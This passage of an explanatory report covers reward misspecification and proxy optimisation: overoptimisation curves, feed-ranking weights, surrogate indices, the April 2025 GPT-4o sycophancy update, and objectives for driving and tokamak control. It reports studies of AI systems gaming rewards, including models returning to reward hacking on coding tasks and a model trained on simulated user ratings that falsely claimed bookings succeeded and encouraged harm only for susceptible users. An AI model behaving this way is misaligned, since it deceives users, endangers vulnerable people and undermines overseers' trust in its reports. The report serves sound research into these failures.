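The main drawback of staying close to a reference policy is that it can limit improvement. In the pandemic test, the penalised policy missed most of the available improvement, reaching −11.17 when −2.65 was possible. A designer can instead use feedback to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that proxies repaired by its method are not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

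### Measuring where the true score peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far a system can safely move from its starting policy. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

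They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one, as in the summary example. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·ln d)

α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the errors lower it later. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. The peak corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or picking the best of about 1,400 responses. At d = 5, the score is back to its starting value of 0.

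Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all reward model sizes, and the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). For example, with α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it also fitted new results with up to 60,000. They attribute the β term mainly to patterns that stop holding outside the training data. For example, longer answers may usually be better, but a policy that keeps lengthening its answers will eventually make them worse.

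A designer can use such curves to decide when to stop optimising. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty gave no better true score at a given KL distance than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on the training settings. Stopping early takes little computation, but the designer has to know where the peak is, either from some measurement of the true result or from a curve from similar experiments. A stopping distance found for one method also can't be applied to another, since reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

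Later work has mostly confirmed the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found a less regular pattern for best-of-n sampling. In some tests, the true reward fell from the start. In others, it was flat or falling for a long time and then rose suddenly, so a designer who stopped at the first decline would miss the late rise. Hacking was more pronounced when the proxy was trained on less data or noisy labels. The paper also tested soft best-of-n, which picks a response at random, favouring those with higher scores. With the right setting, it reached the same peak as ordinary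 best-of-n and then stayed almost level.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues (2026) proposed one. In their model, the true gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K can't exceed

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many normal draws rises only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The distance allowed should therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of the data. By this rule, 500 times as many comparisons justify a KL limit only about 6.2 higher.

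They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) and ln M fit almost equally well, explaining 99.2 and 99.0 per cent of the variation in the peak score. The evidence for the square root was stronger with larger proxies. With either formula, the returns from more data diminish quickly. As in the 2022 study, a model supplied all the labels, so neither study measures the gap between what human raters choose and what they want.

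### Fresh feedback

As the Atari experiments showed, new comparisons are more useful if they come from the policy's current behaviour. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the final score rises by

β·d·ln k

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, a single stage gives a score of 1.23 and two stages give 2.61. These scores are calculated, not measured, and assume that every new reward model has the same α and β. The formula must fail at some point, because making the stages ever shorter could not keep raising the score. Each stage also needs more human judgements.

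### More capable systems

A smooth curve gives some warning before results get worse, but some systems get worse suddenly. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt deliberately gave agents faulty hand-written rewards in several environments, including the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues later used. According to Skalse and colleagues, this led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. In some, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed. Pan and colleagues linked hacking to the agent's power to optimise, which suggests that a proxy safe for a weak agent may not be safe for a stronger one.

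Later evidence is mixed on whether more capable models make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the true score peaked at almost the same distance for both. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking in one coding environment appeared only above a certain model size. But *SpecBench* (2026), which compares coding systems' scores on visible and hidden tests, found that more capable models had smaller gaps between the two, though even the strongest still had a gap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) starts from the view that hacking gets worse as models get smarter, but its explanation is a hypothesis, and the SpecBench results suggest the opposite.

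I think these findings are compatible, because a more capable system is better both at finding exploits and at doing the task properly. Training reinforces one or the other depending partly on which earns more reward. An experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this. Two small language models solved coding problems honestly for a while and then returned to hacking. When the experimenters limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, both models returned to hacking sooner. With easier problems, one model never returned to hacking, but the other did, and it still solved fewer problems correctly than the first.

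## What happens when users' reactions are the signal?

Few companies can wait for the result they care about. A video site knows within seconds whether a visitor clicked on a video, and within the hour how much of it they watched. But it has to wait six months to learn whether the visitor still uses the site by then, and may never learn whether the videos did them any good. Developers of chat assistants have the same problem. A thumbs-up arrives at once, but advice about a quarrel with a sister may turn out badly a year later, when the user has forgotten the chat.

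Most companies therefore optimise the early reactions, much as the designers of the content feed in the previous section optimised revenue and engagement.

### One score from many reactions

A feed ranker is the program that decides which posts a user sees first. It usually starts with a learned model that predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of reaction in April 2023, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A ranker of this kind then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

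score = w₁·P(reaction 1) + w₂·P(reaction 2) + …

In a made-up example, a feed could show a user either a friend's holiday photo or an angry political post first. A like has a weight of 1, and the designers are choosing between weights of 2 and 5 for a comment.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with comment weight 2 | Score with comment weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
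| Political post | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The photo ranks first at a weight of 2, and the political post ranks first at a weight of 5. The order changes when the weight passes 3, even though the user and the predictions stay the same.

The probabilities are learned estimates, which engineers can check by counting reactions. The weights reflect what the company wants, so counting comments cannot show that a comment is worth five likes.

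Milli (2022) argues in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* that reactions are only noisy evidence of whether a post was of value to the user, and should not be treated as the objective. Her method starts from one rare but clear signal, such as a click on "don't show me this", and uses it to learn how the other reactions relate to value. Even a crude version of this idea can change which post ranks first. Suppose one user in 1,000 would hide the photo, one in 100 would hide the political post, and the designers give hiding a weight of −20. With a comment weight of 5, the photo now scores 0.28 and the political post 0.18, so the photo comes first again.

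Milli applied her method to millions of Twitter users. She had no record of true value to compare the results with, so she assessed them qualitatively.

### When companies changed the signal

In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people watched for longer over videos that got more clicks, because people can click on a misleading title and leave after ten seconds. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would prioritise "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. It is harder to increase watch time and comments than clicks with a misleading title, but they are still early reactions.

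Companies usually evaluate such changes with A/B tests, which show the new version to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run at least 10,000 tests a year, and a typical test lasts between three days and three months. A few much longer tests show how early results can mislead.

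| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5 per cent after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent users only the notifications it judged relevant | Time spent fell | Time spent up after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from a random group's ranking | Most activity measures up after a month | Activity down after two years |

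Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse results. These users put more effort into rewording their searches, which a designer counting searches could have mistaken for growing interest, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

Most of the experts at the workshop still thought such reversals were rare, and agreed that published work exaggerates them because they make interesting reading. Microsoft once looked for a test in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. The experts expected exceptions mainly in changes to content quality, pricing, and games that press players to spend money. This is expert opinion more than measurement, because companies seldom run long tests and usually stop a version early if it is clearly doing harm.

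### What Twitter users said they wanted

An A/B test that counts visits can't show whether users are glad of what they see. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 people in the United States to ask them directly. All of them used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in a single random order.

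The table gives the difference between the ranker's choices and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

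Participants liked the choices of Twitter's ranker slightly better overall but its political choices less. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranker than with a list of recent tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranker to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed that companies select rankers that bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

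Most of these effects are modest, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit also captured only one moment. Milli and colleagues point to a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect of the ranking on users' hostility towards political opponents after up to three months. But comparing the ranker's selection with recent tweets made it possible to separate the ranker's effect from that of people choosing to follow angry accounts, which earlier studies could not do.

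### Asking people instead

One alternative is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had judged. These lists were less angry and less partisan than the ranker's, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers saw fewer tweets from their opponents.

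A person's considered answer can therefore reflect their bias, just as a click can. The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and the ranker picked about half of them, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side. But that rule adds an aim chosen by the designers rather than by users.

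Explicit feedback is also scarcer than clicks. Everyone who opens the app produces clicks, but most people never fill in a survey or press "don't show me this".

The best argument for still asking users what they want is that people with different wishes can make the same choices, as with Alice's vegetables. Someone who watches celebrity clips every evening may enjoy them, or may be unable to resist them and wish the site would stop offering them. Milli's thesis analyses this case with an economic model in which a person first chooses a menu and later, under temptation, chooses an item from it. She shows that a system that observes only the later choices and assumes they are rational cannot infer what the person wanted beforehand.

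A system can learn this by asking people to compare menus. The number of comparisons her method needs for n items grows as n² log n, or as n log n if an approximate answer is enough. That is feasible for a few dozen categories of video but not for every video on a large site. The method also assumes that people correctly anticipate their own temptations.

### Predicting results months ahead

If the aim is a result that the company can eventually observe, such as continued use, designers can try to predict it. The economist Susan Athey and three co-authors proposed the best-known method, the surrogate index. It combines several short-term measures into one prediction of a long-term outcome:

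index = E[Y | S, X]

Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of short-term measures, X is what the company knew about the user beforehand, and E is the average Y among past users with the same S and X.

For example, a video site might find from its records that

active days in month six = 2 + 3 × (active days in week one) + 0.5 × (videos finished in week one)

In a one-week test, a new home page raises the average number of active days by 0.1 but lowers the number of finished videos by 1. The predicted long-term effect is 3 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.2 active days. A designer who looked only at active days during the test would have launched the page, but the negative index is a reason not to.

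*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this calculation:

- The test must assign users to the new version at random, or at least in a way that the recorded facts about them fully explain.
- Once the designer knows S and X, learning which version a user had must tell them nothing more about Y. This is the surrogacy assumption, and it requires the whole long-term effect to show up in the short-term measures.
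- The link between the short-term measures and the outcome must be the same in the test as in the records.

A new feature can easily break the last two. Suppose the site starts awarding a badge for visiting seven days in a row, and average active days in week one rise by 0.5. The formula predicts 1.5 more active days in month six. But past users who came every day did so because they liked the videos, while some of the new daily visitors come for the badge and may soon tire of it. One expert at the workshop warned similarly about a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days.

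A permanent change to a ranking algorithm keeps affecting users long after the first week, so measurements from that week can't capture its full effect.

User records can also be misleading. Suppose that people with plenty of free time watch ten videos a week and 80 per cent stay for six months, while busy people watch four and 50 per cent stay. A formula fitted to these figures adds 5 percentage points of retention for each extra video. If autoplay makes everyone watch two more videos, the formula predicts a gain of 10 points, even though autoplay doesn't give anyone more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes of this kind lead to overestimates, and that early engagement can even rise while retention falls. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods that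 relied on user records often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

Sigerson and colleagues therefore recommend learning the link from past experiments where possible. This method can also mislead. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its early and late figures will both be high, and the two will appear linked even when the new version had no effect. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. The larger obstacle is that an index with ten ingredients needs at least ten long experiments, and many companies have too few.

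*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) tests such predictions at Netflix by comparing decisions based on early data with decisions based on later measurements. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 per cent of the tests. The paper concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the gain from testing more ideas outweighs the occasional error. That seems right for routine changes, but the 95 per cent includes tests in which both decisions were not to launch, and two months is much shorter than the six months that many platforms care about.

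The Netflix result also casts doubt on complicated indices, because the predictor there was the early value of the same measure. The experts at the workshop agreed that this is often hard to beat. It works less well for rare events such as holiday bookings. It can also mislead when the outcome is revenue, because a company can often raise revenue quickly by annoying its customers. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes such a case. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. After the first month, effects estimated with a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those on actual 18-month revenue. Sigerson and colleagues add that the comparison between the index's policy and one trained on the true outcome had little statistical power.

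All of these are outcomes for the company, so the person who wishes they could stop watching celebrity clips still counts as a success at six months, just as they did in the first week.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chat assistants can have the same problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, then the company's main chat model, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. As in a feed, the weight given to each signal affects the result.

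The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

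Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and so did A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy, and it went ahead because the users had responded well. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

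In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Whether that would have helped depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports, citing four employees, that users of the sycophantic version were more likely to come back daily. A measure of return visits would therefore have favoured the update, at least over the period of the test.

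OpenAI still measures how often users return. In August 2025, its post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came for, but that it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Two months later, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Such a target affects which trained models the company chooses to release, even though it isn't a reward in training.

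### Training on simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once in the update, so its account can't isolate the effect of the ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on user feedback under controlled conditions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round, they trained the model towards the well-rated conversations and away from the badly rated ones.

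Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because the simulated users could not see the error and rated the model lower when it admitted one. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft if the user wanted encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to encourage harm in conversations with the susceptible users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. As a hypothetical example, if honest advice satisfied 90 per cent of ordinary users and 20 per cent of susceptible ones, and encouragement did the reverse, the model would get the most approval by encouraging only the susceptible users.

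| Policy | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 88.6% |
| Encourages everyone | 21.4% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 90.0% |

A model that couldn't tell the users apart would score best by being honest, but one that can gains another 1.4 points by treating them differently. In the experiment, the model distinguished users by background details in the conversation, even when those details did not describe the susceptible users as gullible. Paid raters, whose comparisons train the usual reward models, are harder to exploit in this way because the model generally has no information about the individual rater.

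Ordinary safeguards only partly worked. Adding safety data, even up to 75 per cent of the training examples, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Standard sycophancy tests showed no difference between the original model and the one trained on users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead started talking users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather.

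No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would give such feedback. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

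### Evidence from 2026

Outsiders can't see the reward weights of commercial assistants, so they have to infer them from behaviour, company statements and court filings. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises their claim that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young users. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share the same counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so the eight suits are not independent findings. Oregon sued in November, alleging that ChatGPT's features were "designed to hook users" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon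 Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats*, 2026). These allegations concern intent, for which internal documents would be much better evidence than the chats.

Experiments can at least show how assistants behave by default. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. People who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The unmodified chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

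A Stanford team reached a similar result with 11 chatbots, which approved of users' conduct nearly 50 per cent more often than people did, according to 24 Chasa's *Проучване*. In another test with more than 1,000 volunteers, those who received flattering answers made less effort to repair a relationship after a conflict. They also trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to ask it for advice again.

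Neither study shows that training on users' ratings caused the agreeableness. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much was already present after a model's initial training on text. A deliberately friendly tone may also contribute. The Indian Express' *Your AI buddy is a sycophant, not a friend* cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* which found that making models warmer could make them substantially more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

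Evidence about longer use is only starting to appear. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study in which three weeks of conversations with sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social contacts. According to the paper, however, nobody has yet demonstrated the full cycle in which the assistant's agreement brings users back, they disclose more, and the assistant exploits what it has learned.

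Reducing the agreeableness may be technically easy. Lee reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree cut replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8 per cent. But if real users react as Hall and Hart's participants did, a company that judges the change by ratings and return visits will conclude that it made the system worse.

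## How are objectives set for vehicles, robots and industrial plants?

Engineers who control physical machines still write most of their objectives by hand, although they increasingly add learned parts. This is because a carmaker can't put a prototype through thousands of real crashes to find out how it should drive, whereas a chat company can collect millions of ratings and withdraw a bad update within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

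### Why engineers still write the formula

Much of what a plant has to do can be expressed in measured quantities, such as temperature and pressure, whose behaviour physics describes well. Model predictive control, a standard method in refineries and chemical plants, predicts the results of possible actions and picks the one with the lowest cost. A simple cost formula might be

cost = (temperature error)² + 4 × (valve change)²

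Suppose a reactor is 5 degrees too cold and each unit of valve opening warms it by 1 degree. Opening the valve by 5 units removes the error but gives a penalty of 4 × 5² = 100. Opening it by 1 unit leaves an error of 4 degrees and gives a penalty of 4² + 4 × 1² = 20, the lowest possible. The controller opens the valve by 1 unit, measures the temperature and repeats the calculation. An engineer who wants a faster response can lower the weight on valve opening below 4.

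The engineer can also set a maximum pressure as a separate constraint, which must hold regardless of any savings elsewhere. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such constraints. It adds everything into one total, so the designer has to decide how many completed trips outweigh a crash.

Hand-written objectives are also easier to justify to other people, though a formula that people can read may still be wrong. Regulators already use simple formulas. California, for example, requires companies to report how far their cars drive per disengagement, which is when the automatic mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) adds that designers have no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward unless they already know the right objective, and that blind trust in one is especially unacceptable where safety is at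 stake.

### Eight checks for a driving reward

Knox and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, and proposed eight checks for faults in a reward. A designer can make most of these checks without training a car, but the search for loopholes starts from bad behaviour seen in a trained one. Failing any of the first four checks shows that the reward is faulty, while failing any of the others is a warning sign.

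| Check | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash halfway above staying parked |
| How much risk does it accept? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| Can a car exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, but one racing car clung to the middle of the track |
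| Is something missing? | For example, passenger comfort |
| Does it count something twice? | For example, a crash penalty and a repair bill |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Does the paper describe the task fully? | Only 1 of 10 |

The first check found rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking and not changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. None of the eight closely studied papers with such rewards separated them from the true objective or offered a guarantee like that of the shaping theorem.

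The third check takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −100. If a car crashes on a share q of its trips, driving beats staying parked when

10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q > 0

This is true whenever q is below 1/11, so a car that crashes on one trip in twelve should keep driving. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway on average, the break-even point is one crash every 105 km, which is ten completed trips plus half of the trip that ends in the crash.

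American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. For the reward to demand that standard on 10 km trips, a crash would have to cost about 829,000 points instead of 100. The most cautious reward that Knox and colleagues examined would still accept a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. (One of the nine came from a racing game, so road standards don't apply to it.)

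The check measures which risks a reward makes worth taking, which can differ from what a trained car does. A car trained with the reward above would still avoid any crash it could prevent by giving up only a few points. But it would take an extra crash risk of one in 1,000 to gain more than 0.11 points, about 1 per cent of a trip.

If the penalty for crashing is large, a car that crashes constantly early in training may learn that the best policy is never to move, so designers have a reason to keep the penalty small. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives competently, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

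Other parts of the objective are harder to get right. A reward for the share of the route completed gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all effects in money, since governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

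*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards other than these eight checks. It also argued that some of the checks are impractical to do by hand, because nobody can review every situation in which a reward might encourage bad driving.

### Learning to drive in self-play

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving system trained at Apple entirely in simulation, without any recordings of people driving. One network controlled all the road users in each simulated world, up to 150 of them. Over a full training run they covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

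The reward was a sum of nine hand-written terms. It gave points for reaching goals, making progress, and staying centred in the lane and aligned with it. It took points away for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and time spent moving. Each simulated driver received its own random weights for most of these terms as an input. Some drivers were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against traffic. After training, the team could choose a cautious driver by setting the weights.

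This driver beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks without having trained on any of them. When every simulated road user had cautious settings, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in the team's own simulator. That is over three times the American average distance between reported crashes, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because all the simulated road users ran the same policy and the simulation left out most of the task of recognising objects with cameras and other sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about real roads can't be made until there are methods for transferring the policy to them.

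The team describes the reward as minimal, but it includes lane-keeping terms of the kind that fail the first check. Red lights also needed some care because the learner discounts later rewards, so a long wait makes the rest of the trip worth less. If each step of 0.3 seconds multiplied later rewards by 0.99, a one-minute wait would cut their value by 87 per cent and a ten-second wait by 28 per cent. A car facing the longer wait might earn more reward by running the light and accepting the penalty. The team therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training, and the cars still waited at longer ones in the benchmarks.

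*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt to use this approach for a car in Tartu, Estonia, with a similar reward and a map of the city. On one set of benchmark routes, the cars scored about 30 points out of 100, against 93 for the Apple system. Their networks were a tenth the size of Apple's and trained on much less driving, so differences in the reward explain only part of the gap.

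The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations. About 84 per cent arose because the benchmark, unlike their own rule, also penalised cars that had crossed the line before the light turned red. In the other 16 per cent, the cars were exploiting the reward. Each stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so a car could drive round it in the oncoming lane without a penalty. The researchers propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red.

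A version of the risk check can also be applied to their published weights. Each waypoint earned 0.25, and even at the strictest setting the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second was only 2. Eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving, were therefore enough to offset one crash, ignoring discounting and the smaller terms. Yet the better of the two trained networks collided with other road users about as rarely as the Apple system did. One likely reason is that, under strict settings, a collision ended the car's run, so it earned no further rewards.

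### Human driving as part of the objective

Some good driving behaviour is hard to put into a formula. For example, Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a stop line. They suggest learning such behaviour from people.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, went further and replaced most of the formula. Their reward was 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. This reward alone doesn't specify which side of the road to use, or even that the car should drive forwards. They therefore trained a small network to imitate recorded human driving, and penalised the driver trained by self-play when its choices differed from that network's.

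They tested the result among recorded human drivers and compared it with a leading imitation method.

| Method | Human data | Collisions at fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
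| Imitation with further tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data hardly reduced them further. But the cars left the road about twice as often as with self-play alone. The recorded drivers also couldn't react to the car, so the test is weak evidence of how real people would respond to it.

Other researchers learn more of the objective. In *SPACeR* (2025), a large model of human driving supplies a reward for human-like behaviour during self-play. In *VL-DPO* (2026), a model that interprets images and text compares possible paths for a car, and its choices train the driving model directly. This worked better than only imitating the path that people had rated highest, and the car doesn't need the judging model after training. How well the method works depends on whether the judging model can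 recognise safe driving.

One way to reduce this dependence is to keep written rules as well. The planner in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) first learns from expert driving and rule-based scores, then from preferences between paths. The paper warns that training on preferences alone can be unstable. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises an earlier method for matching people's driving style without explicitly considering safety, and tunes its own policy towards safer paths.

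### Controlling plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a very hot gas, in place in the hope of producing energy by nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network to control the 19 magnetic coils of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, adjusting them 10,000 times a second. Experiments last only seconds, so the network learned in a simulator and then ran on the real tokamak without further training.

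Its objective was hand-designed. For each experiment the designers chose some of the following terms:

| Term | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Plasma current | Difference from the requested current |
| Edge | Distance from the target points to the plasma's edge |
| Position and shape | Where the centre is, how wide the plasma is, and how stretched or triangular |
| X-points | Whether the places where the magnetic boundary crosses itself are where the designers want them, and whether there are unwanted ones |
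| Limit point | Where the plasma touches the wall, or which X-point bounds it |
| Coils | Differences between certain coil currents, and voltages outside the allowed range |

These terms have different units, so the designers converted each error into a quality between 0 and 1. They set a "good" error, which gives a quality near 1, and a "bad" error, which gives one near 0. They could then combine the qualities q with weights w as

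Σ w·q·e^(αq) / Σ w·e^(αq)

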